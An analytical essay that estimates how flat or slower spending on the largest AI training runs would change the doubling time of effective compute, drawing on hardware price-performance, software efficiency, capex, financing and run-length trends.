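# How slower growth in spending on the largest AI training runs would change the pace of AI progress

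## What is counted, and the answer if all other gains continue

Developers train a large AI model with a program that feeds it data or practice tasks and gradually adjusts its internal settings, many billions of numbers, until the model does well. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and the runs that produce the most capable models use many thousands of specialised chips for months. Bigger runs have generally produced better models, so developers have kept making them bigger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, finds that the computation in training runs has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and that most of this growth came from higher spending.

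The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training costs at 3.5x a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion would be followed five years later by one that costs $525 billion, so growth will presumably slow well before then. AI progress would continue, because chips deliver more computation per dollar each year and better methods get more out of each computation. We can calculate how much of the present pace would remain with fairly simple arithmetic, if we make one large assumption about software.

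### From dollars to effective compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training run at any given time is the one that used the most compute of any run behind a released model. The "frontier" of AI means, roughly, the models produced by runs near that size.

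Before the final training run that produces a named model, developers use a great deal of compute on experiments at various scales, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies Epoch AI could examine, which included the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, training runs and any AI systems that do research work, but not the compute that serves customers. Experiment compute is the part of research compute used to try out ideas. A developer can hold the budget for its largest run flat and still buy more experiment compute every year, and it matters whether it does.

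*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two steps by which spending improves a model. First, developers turn dollars into operations. The rate depends on price-performance, which is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Developers then turn those operations into performance, at a rate that depends on software efficiency. Software efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

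Researchers measure that factor by fixing a level of performance and finding how little compute newer methods need to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, a newer network could match that accuracy with 44 times less compute. Because the target was fixed, all of the saving came from better methods.

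Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, relative to a base year. Suppose that better software lets a developer do with one unit of compute what took three units a year ago. Then a run of 100 units this year counts as 300 of last year's units. The extra 200 units are compute that the old methods would have needed to reach the same result, not operations that any chip performs. This is close to the definition used by Hernandez and Brown, who imagine scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute and data, but no better methods, until they match the models of 2018. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its main input because one number is easier to follow than two.

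Expressing effective compute as a single number assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute on small and large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that this may not be true. Effective compute also measures an input, so doubling it does not make a model twice as good at any particular task.

### Factors multiply, growth rates add

Between 2012 and 2018, on the figures that Hernandez and Brown used, the compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, while software efficiency grew 25-fold. They multiplied the two and got 7.5 million. Multiplication is right because each of the 300,000 units did the work of 25 old ones. (They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, since it applies a figure from image recognition to systems that play games and process language. They also thought that 25 was probably too low.)

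The example also allows a rough estimate of progress under flat budgets. At the original pace of Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, chips improve about 8-fold in six years. Software improved 25-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 40,000 for money and the ability to run more chips in parallel. If budgets had stayed flat and software had still improved just as fast, effective compute would have grown 200-fold instead of 7.5 million-fold. That is somewhat fewer than 8 doublings instead of 23, or about a third of the pace.

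*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) does the same multiplication with annual growth, combining 4x from compute with 2.5x from algorithms to get 10x a year. The required growth in spending can be calculated in a similar way. Compute that grows 4x a year grows 16x in two years. Better chips supply 2x of that, so spending has to grow 8x over the same two years.

Yearly factors are awkward for comparing contributions, and logarithms fix this. The growth rate of a quantity is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up:

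growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of dollars + growth rate of price-performance + growth rate of software efficiency

Epoch AI uses this method to divide up the growth of compute itself. For leading models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of the run 1.53x. The logarithms are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, so the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth. (The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because each series lacks data for different models.) More chips and longer runs both cost money. A flat budget per run caps their combined cost, though a developer can still trade one against the other.

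The same sum applies to at least one measure of what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows that the growth rate of the time horizon equals the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by a number for how strongly the horizon responds to compute. If that number stays constant, halving the growth rate of effective compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

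Combining the doubling times of several gains requires going back to their growth rates, because doubling times neither add nor multiply. A quantity's doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its continuous growth rate. Dollars that grow 3.5x a year double every 6.6 months, price-performance at 1.49x doubles every 21 months, and software efficiency at 3x doubles every 7.6 months. Because all three are growing, their product doubles faster than any one of them. It doubles every 3.0 months, whereas the three doubling times add up to 35 months and average about 12. Adding or subtracting 6.6 months therefore doesn't give the effect of a spending freeze on the combined doubling time.

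### The calculation

The calculation below uses two published growth rates and one assumed rate, and it is not a forecast by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's dashboard lists growth in training cost at 3.5x a year. Price-performance improves 1.49x a year, a rate Epoch AI derives from the chips sold since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. The agreement is reassuring, though the two series cover different years. The assumed rate, used for illustration, is 3x a year for software, the central figure in several studies.

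While spending keeps growing, it rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, price-performance by 1.49 and software efficiency by 3. Together they multiply effective compute by 3.5 × 1.49 × 3 = 15.6 a year. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 1.25, 0.40 and 1.10, which add up to 2.75. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by 2.75 gives a doubling time of 0.252 years, or 3.0 months.

If each new largest run costs the same as the last one after inflation, the factor for dollars is 1 and its growth rate is 0. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 1.49 × 3 = 4.5 a year, a growth rate of just under 1.5, and doubles every 5.6 months.

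In the intermediate case, spending growth slows but doesn't stop. If spending per run grows 1.5x a year, effective compute grows 6.7x a year and doubles every 4.4 months.

So the freeze makes the doubling time 1.8 times as long. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes two and a half years without the freeze and a little over four and a half with it. The time needed depends on the growth rate, and spending contributes 1.25 of the 2.75 in growth rates, or 46%. The freeze therefore cuts the growth rate by 46%, although the yearly factor falls by more than two-thirds, from 15.6 to 4.5.

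The result depends a good deal on the rate for software, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The table repeats the calculation for 2x and 10x.

| Software efficiency grows | Doubling time, dollars per run growing 3.5x a year | Doubling time, dollars growing 1.5x a year | Doubling time, flat budget per run | Flat budget compared with 3.5x growth |
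|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 3.5 months | 5.6 months | 7.6 months | 2.1 times as long |
| 3x a year | 3.0 months | 4.4 months | 5.6 months | 1.8 times as long |
| 10x a year | 2.1 months | 2.7 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 times as long |

Spending growth matters less when software improves quickly, because the other two sources of growth then make up for a flat budget sooner. In every row, one year of flat spending leaves the largest run with 3.5 times less effective compute than it would otherwise have had. With software improving 2x a year, a developer on a flat budget needs another 14 months to reach the level that growing budgets would have delivered after one year. At 3x it needs another 10 months, and at 10x less than six. Spending adds 1.25 to the logarithmic growth rate in each case, but that is a smaller share of the total when software improves quickly.

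All of these figures come from the independent model, in which software efficiency keeps improving at the same pace whatever happens to spending. They also assume that budgets stop growing overnight, which would not happen in a real industry.

### The frontier, the price of a fixed capability, and progress per dollar

How fast the frontier moves, how fast an existing capability gets cheaper and how much progress a dollar buys are separate questions, and a freeze on the largest budgets affects them differently. People often confuse the first two, arguing that progress can hardly depend on giant budgets because a model that was very expensive two years ago now has a cheap equivalent.

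Pilz and colleagues distinguish the first two. They call the fall in the money needed to reach a given performance the access effect, and the rise in the performance that a given amount of money buys the performance effect. In their example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost 4x a year. The flat-budget column of the table describes the performance effect, with investment held constant. The frontier has moved faster than that because the leading developers also raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

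In the independent model, the training cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, regardless of the budget for the largest run. So a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches today's frontier in about a year and a half. The leader's spending affects only how far the frontier has moved by then.

Falling prices are therefore weak evidence about a spending slowdown, though the measured falls can be very large. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. The 60x figure would be wrong as the table's rate for software, because some of the savings come from distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger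 one that has already been trained. As Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level but does not raise the level that the largest runs can reach.

The price of using models, as opposed to training them, also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 5x to 10x a year. It also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run, so setting a new score can become more expensive even as matching an old one gets cheaper.

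Progress per dollar can keep improving while the frontier slows. Suppose this year's run costs $100 million and software improves 3x a year. If budgets grow, next year's run costs $350 million and has 15.6 times the effective compute. If the budget stays flat, next year's run costs $100 million and has 4.5 times the effective compute. In both cases, effective compute per dollar is 4.5 times this year's.

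The flat budget looks better when measured by cost per doubling of effective compute, which is the price of a new run divided by the doublings it adds. With growing budgets, effective compute doubles about four times a year, and each doubling costs $88 million in the first year and about $310 million in the second. With a flat budget, it doubles only a little over twice a year, at a steady $46 million per doubling. An investor might well prefer the flat budget, but progress toward a given capability would still be slower by the same factor of 1.8.

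### The assumption underneath

All of this assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. That may not hold, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and some methods show their benefits only in large runs. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* says that future progress from algorithms, as well as from compute, depends on how fast investment grows. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that, in the long run, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to that of experiment compute, so a slowdown in compute slows software too.

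A flat budget for the largest run does not by itself cause that effect, at least not through experiments. A developer that caps its largest run while its experiment compute keeps growing could stay fairly close to the figures in the flat-budget column. If all research spending stops growing, those figures are probably too optimistic. In the extreme case, software would also stop improving, and effective compute would double every 21 months from better chips alone.

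## How spending could slow, and when compute would follow

Growth in spending could slow for reasons such as a shortage of cash or finished data centres. Growth in compute would slow only after a delay, because developers keep using the chips they already have.

### What the largest runs have cost

AI companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, so researchers have to estimate it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network equipment, which lose about 28% of their value each year as better chips come out. It calculates the cost of a run by adding the value the hardware lost during the run to the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although someone had to spend $800 million on the hardware before the run could start.

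This cost grew 2.4x a year from 2016 (90% interval: 2.0x to 2.9x) across 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out. Pricing the runs at public rental rates instead roughly doubled the average cost but barely changed the growth rate, which was 2.5x a year. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend continued.

Epoch AI's current estimate of cost growth, the 3.5x a year used in the first section, is much higher than 2.4x. If costs have instead grown 2.4x a year, effective compute now doubles every 3.5 months rather than every 3.0, and a spending freeze would make the doubling time 1.6 times as long rather than 1.8 times.

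GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, allows a rough check on how fast spending has grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of a little under $400 million. If GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, twice its amortised cost, then the cost of OpenAI's largest run grew fivefold in two years, or 2.2x a year. That is closer to the older trend, but two runs by one company are weak evidence.

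### A ceiling calculated in 2018

Costs cannot grow like this forever, and Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long they could. OpenAI had just found that the compute in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, which is tenfold in a little under a year. Hardware was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His footnotes contain a small slip, which treats years per tenfold increase as tenfold increases per year. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the conclusions barely change.)

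He started with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion a year, so he assumed that no company could spend more than that on one experiment. He set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

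Raising spending from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach their ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the government would reach its ceiling in five or six. If specialised chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years more. Carey therefore concluded that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and mid-2028.

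The trend ended far below either ceiling. Even at Carey's slower rate, continuing it would have required a $20 billion experiment by early 2023. GPT-4 came out that March, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for its whole development, including experiments, cost about $90 million, less than 1/200 of that amount. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown 5x a year, compared with nearly 11x in the trend Carey examined. In 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee that he expected the old pace to last another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

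Carey described his figures as upper bounds and allowed that the trend might stop sooner, so his argument still holds. But an upper bound gives only the latest date growth can end, and it may end long before then. The same is true of the calculation with today's numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $400 million in 2024 and costs rise 3.5x a year, a single run would cost $20 billion in late 2027 and $200 billion about two years later. At 2.4x a year, it would reach those costs in early 2029 and late 2031.

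### What could slow spending now

Long build times may slow growth before a shortage of money does. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that bigger projects take longer to finish, which by itself slows growth. A developer can rent a thousand chips within days, but a much larger project needs new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
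|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

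Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale. This slows spending because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once to something with very uncertain returns. They pay for one step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, and each wait is longer than the last. In mid-2025 OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would push this back to about 2035, which would reduce average growth over the decade to 1.5x a year. If spending per run followed the same path, effective compute would double every 4.4 months instead of every 3.0, as in the intermediate case in the first section.

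The estimate is rough. Its closing caveat gives eight months per tenfold increase as the central figure, rather than a year, and four months as plausible. Some builders are also much faster than the table indicates. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Spending had not slowed by 2026. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the amount in 2025.

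The leading developers have also increased their compute by using a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies with 20% of the stock kept growing 4x a year while the stock grew 3x, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips.

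That supply was growing 2.6x a year by November 2026, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. If the largest run's compute grew only that fast, and software kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would double about every 4 months. To keep compute growing 4x a year instead, with chips improving 1.49x a year, purchases would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output, they would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Josh You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

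Investors mostly worry about cash. Much of the money for data centres comes from the "hyperscalers", the large technology companies that build them: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet. In June 2026, their capital expenditure (capex) was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder.

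The five companies spent $230.4 billion in the quarter, more than double the year before and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined shortfall of about $45 billion, compared with a $36 billion surplus a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The biggest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing these results.

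The companies have nevertheless barely changed their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest spenders' combined 2026 guidance at $720–740 billion in October, against $720–745 billion in July. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, not because it was short of cash. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to increase investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Fund managers are less sure that this will last. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of them expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more.

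Analysts' forecasts already include a plateau. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030, which is close to a flat hardware budget. The forecasts could be well off, since analysts have been badly wrong over much shorter periods. Their consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

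There is also decent evidence that money will remain available for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, guaranteed most of the debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Growing revenue helps too. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion between January and August 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

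This evidence is less reassuring for the later 2020s. A guarantee from Google is worth most while Google has cash to spare, and the cash from Alphabet's operations no longer covers its investment. If several hyperscalers cut spending at the same time, guarantees could become scarce just when developers needed them.

### Flat purchases still add compute

If the analysts are right and spending on hardware stops growing, the stock of compute will still grow, because each year's new chips add to older ones that still work.

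If a stock of compute tripled last year from 1 unit to 3, as the world's stock did in 2025, last year's purchases added 2 units. The same money now buys 1.49x as much compute, so this year's purchases add about 3 units and the stock doubles to about 6. The table continues the example with constant spending and no retirements. Its last column shows how fast effective compute doubles if software improves 3x a year and the largest run keeps using the same share of the stock for the same length of time.

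| Year | Compute added | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock | Doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0x | 3.8 months |
| First flat year | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0x | 4.7 months |
| Second | 4.4 | 10.4 | 1.7x | 5.0 months |
| Third | 6.6 | 17.0 | 1.6x | 5.2 months |
| Fourth | 9.9 | 26.9 | 1.6x | 5.3 months |
| Long run | | | 1.49x | 5.6 months |

After four years of flat spending, there is nine times as much compute as at the start, compared with 81 times if it had kept tripling every year. Growth slows gradually. It is fast at first because a stock that has just tripled is small compared with a year's purchases. As the stock gets larger, the same purchases add proportionally less, and eventually the growth rate depends only on how fast chips improve.

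Ignoring retirements makes little difference, because the oldest chips supply a small part of the total. Owners also have good reason to keep them running, since a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to the Epoch AI finance page.

By the same method, Vanguard's forecast implies that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.3x in 2027, 1.9x in 2028, and 1.6x to 1.7x in each of 2029 and 2030. This assumes that chip purchases follow total capex and that the stock has just grown 2.6x.

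Construction time would also delay the effect of a spending cut on compute. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so projects begun before a cut would still be opening long after it. The largest known data centre in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Lenders are paying out most of the debt for Anthropic's chips in stages until the summer of 2027. A company that wanted to save money faster could cancel chip orders and leave buildings partly empty, and it would then have less compute than planned within a quarter or two.

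Only the owner of the chips gets this cushion. A developer that rents compute on a constant yearly budget can expand its compute only as fast as rental prices fall, and those prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. For such a developer, the flat-budget column in the first section applies from the first year, or may even be too optimistic.

### Moving compute from experiments to the final run

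A developer can also enlarge its biggest run without raising its total spending, by moving chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only around $500 million of this, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. It puts the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax.

The figure for OpenAI is approximate. It comes from documents that investors received in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research amount was spread over several years, and Epoch AI doubled it on the assumption that "several" meant two. Without the doubling, final runs would have taken about 12%.

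A developer that raised the share for final training runs from 10% to 40% could make those runs four times as large while cutting everything else by a third. That increase equals about 13 months of growth at 3.5x a year. In its study of lead times, Epoch AI expected something similar, with training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two after investment slows.

Developers can move research compute into a final training run only once, and doing so leaves less for the experiments that lead to better software. Recently OpenAI has done the opposite. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore probably had more research compute to redirect in 2025 than the year before.

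### Longer runs

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find the run length that best balances these effects.

Suppose a run has to finish by time T, and the developer chooses the starting time S. Whatever hardware and methods it has at the start, it keeps until the end. If the effective compute that a developer can get per day improves at a continuous rate g, then the total for the run is proportional to

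e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor grows if the developer waits, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) − 1 = 0, so the best length, T − S, is 1/g. Waiting one more day improves every remaining day of the run by the same small percentage but shortens the run by a day. Losing a day hardly matters in a three-year run, so waiting is worthwhile, but it matters a lot in a three-week run.

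If budgets, chips and methods all improve, g is the sum of their growth rates. The illustrative rates from the first section add up to 2.75, so the best run length is 1/2.75 years, or 4.4 months. When spending stops growing, g falls to about 1.5 and the best length rises to 8.0 months. The developer gains less by waiting, so it should start earlier and train for longer. With the slower rates that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, the same change lengthens the best run from 6.5 months to 1.2 years.

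A training run of 8.0 months performs 1.8 times as many operations as one of 4.4 months on the same chips. But to meet the same deadline, the longer run has to start 3.6 months earlier, so it would miss the improvement in chips and methods during those months, a factor of nearly 1.6. The net gain in effective compute is only about 16%, or a little over a month of progress at the slower pace.

The model assumes that a developer cannot add hardware during a run. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a version that relaxes this assumption but keeps the methods fixed during the run. A developer then has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, because it can spend new money as it arrives. At the illustrative rates, the run length in this version is 6.1 months while spending grows. Once spending stops growing, it is 8.0 months, the same as in the original model, so runs lengthen by less.

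Epoch AI's own estimate of the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI assumes software progress of 3x a year and hardware progress of 1.35x, and leaves out budgets because, it argues, developers can add new chips during a run. One divided by the sum of those two growth rates is 8.6 months. This differs from the 8.0 months above only because the hardware rate is different.

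Actual training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If the limit holds, that contribution will end soon even if budgets keep growing, and compute growth will slow unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

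Developers may not follow this logic closely. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critique of the model, reports that past run lengths fit all of the model's upper bounds except the shortest, but do not support its account of how researchers behave. The formula is probably better for judging when a run has become wastefully long than for predicting how long it will last.

Training for longer and giving final runs a larger share of the chips both take research compute away from experiments. If final runs use 10% of research compute, they can grow at most tenfold before they use all of it, whether through more chips, more months or both. Budgets growing 3.5x a year would allow the same increase in 22 months without cutting experiments.

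## How much more computing power a dollar buys each year

Once a developer on a flat budget has lengthened its runs and moved chips over from experiments, its largest run grows only as fast as price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys. The calculation in the first section used growth of 1.49x a year, Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold since 2023. Older estimates are closer to 1.3x. Both figures come from years when spending on AI chips was growing, and a slump in spending could change the rate.

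### Speed divided by price

To estimate price-performance, Epoch AI divides the total computing speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Researchers have to choose which price and which speed to count.

A purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* points out. A rental price has to cover them, along with the owner's profit, and it can change a lot within months. Epoch AI uses purchase prices for the chip alone, without the server. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's, whose prices include the designer's profit. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

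Speed usually means the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. In training, developers achieve between 20% and 70% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). This fraction affects the growth rate only if it changes, which it can do in either direction. Peak speed has doubled every 2.3 years, but the rate at which memory supplies data has doubled only about every four years, so newer chips may spend more time waiting for data. Usable speed can also grow faster than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6x, though this concerns the use of trained models, not training.

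Chips also calculate faster when they use numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit numbers, and about 30 times as many on 8-bit numbers. A study that tracks only 32-bit speed doesn't capture these gains. Epoch AI's current measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches its H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore gets up to twice as many operations per dollar, while price-performance by Epoch AI's measure stays the same. Doubling operations per dollar through better chips would take 21 months at 1.49x a year. But developers can't keep reducing the number of bits, and they often train with longer numbers because short ones can make a model less accurate.

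Inflation makes the least difference. Price-performance grew 45% a year in ordinary dollars and 49% in constant ones.

### Why the estimates range from 30% to 49%

The 49% estimate has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% and averages over very uneven progress. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew only 6% a year because most of the money went to the same H100 and H200 chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The first big Blackwell chip, the GB200, delivered 1.9 times as much speed per dollar as an H100 at its launch in late 2024. The GB300 added another third a few months later.

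By the end of 2025, these two chips accounted for almost 80% of all spending, and the switch was nearly over. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that average price-performance rose only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters. The next jump would have to come from a newer generation of chips. A developer that froze its budget in early 2023 would have gained very little from better chips for well over a year, while one that froze it in mid-2024 would have doubled its compute within about a year.

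The older figure comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), and other estimates are similar. In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar rose 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. The rate was 40% for GPUs that AI researchers commonly used and 26% for whichever GPU offered the most speed per dollar each month. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers whole systems, including servers and networks. From 2019 to 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5x a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3x a year.

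Timing probably explains most of the gap. Rahman published in October 2024, and the supercomputer data end in early March 2025, when few large Blackwell systems were running. The methods also differ. For the older estimate, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the result covers the chips on offer and part of the equipment around them. The newer estimate covers the chips customers bought, without that equipment.

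Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, speed per dollar rose 2.8-fold for Nvidia's main chips alone, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. The low prices that Epoch AI assigns to Google's and Amazon's chips therefore do not explain the faster growth.

Some longer-term evidence also supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Over nine years, that again works out at 49% a year. But this compares only two chips, and part of the gain came from a change that can't be repeated, which was the introduction after the P100 of tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that dominate AI training. Josh You of Epoch AI still used a historical rate of about 30% in May 2026. For a freeze that lasts many years, 1.49x may be somewhat optimistic, since it is based on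 only three years of sales and one very large jump.

### What the difference does to a flat budget

The table shows how quickly the largest run would grow if its budget stayed flat, both with no software progress (middle column) and with software efficiency improving 3x a year (last column).

| Price-performance grows | Compute doubles every | Effective compute doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06x a year (2023 to mid-2024) | 143 months | 7.2 months |
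| 1.3x (older estimates) | 32 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.36x (low end of the current estimate) | 27 months | 5.9 months |
| 1.49x (current estimate) | 21 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.66x (high end) | 16 months | 5.2 months |

Without software progress, the same budget buys 3.7 times as much compute after five years if compute per dollar grows 1.3x a year, and 7.3 times as much if it grows 1.49x a year. If software improves 3x a year, it supplies most of the growth, and the choice between the two rates changes the doubling time by only about two weeks. An error in the chip estimate is therefore serious only if software progress slows as well.

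### Weaker demand would make chips cheaper

If one developer froze its budget, chip prices would hardly change, because others would buy the chips it didn't. An industry-wide slump would affect them more. Spending on AI chips rose every quarter from 2023 to 2025, so there is no recent slump to study, but there is good evidence of what happens to prices when demand surges.

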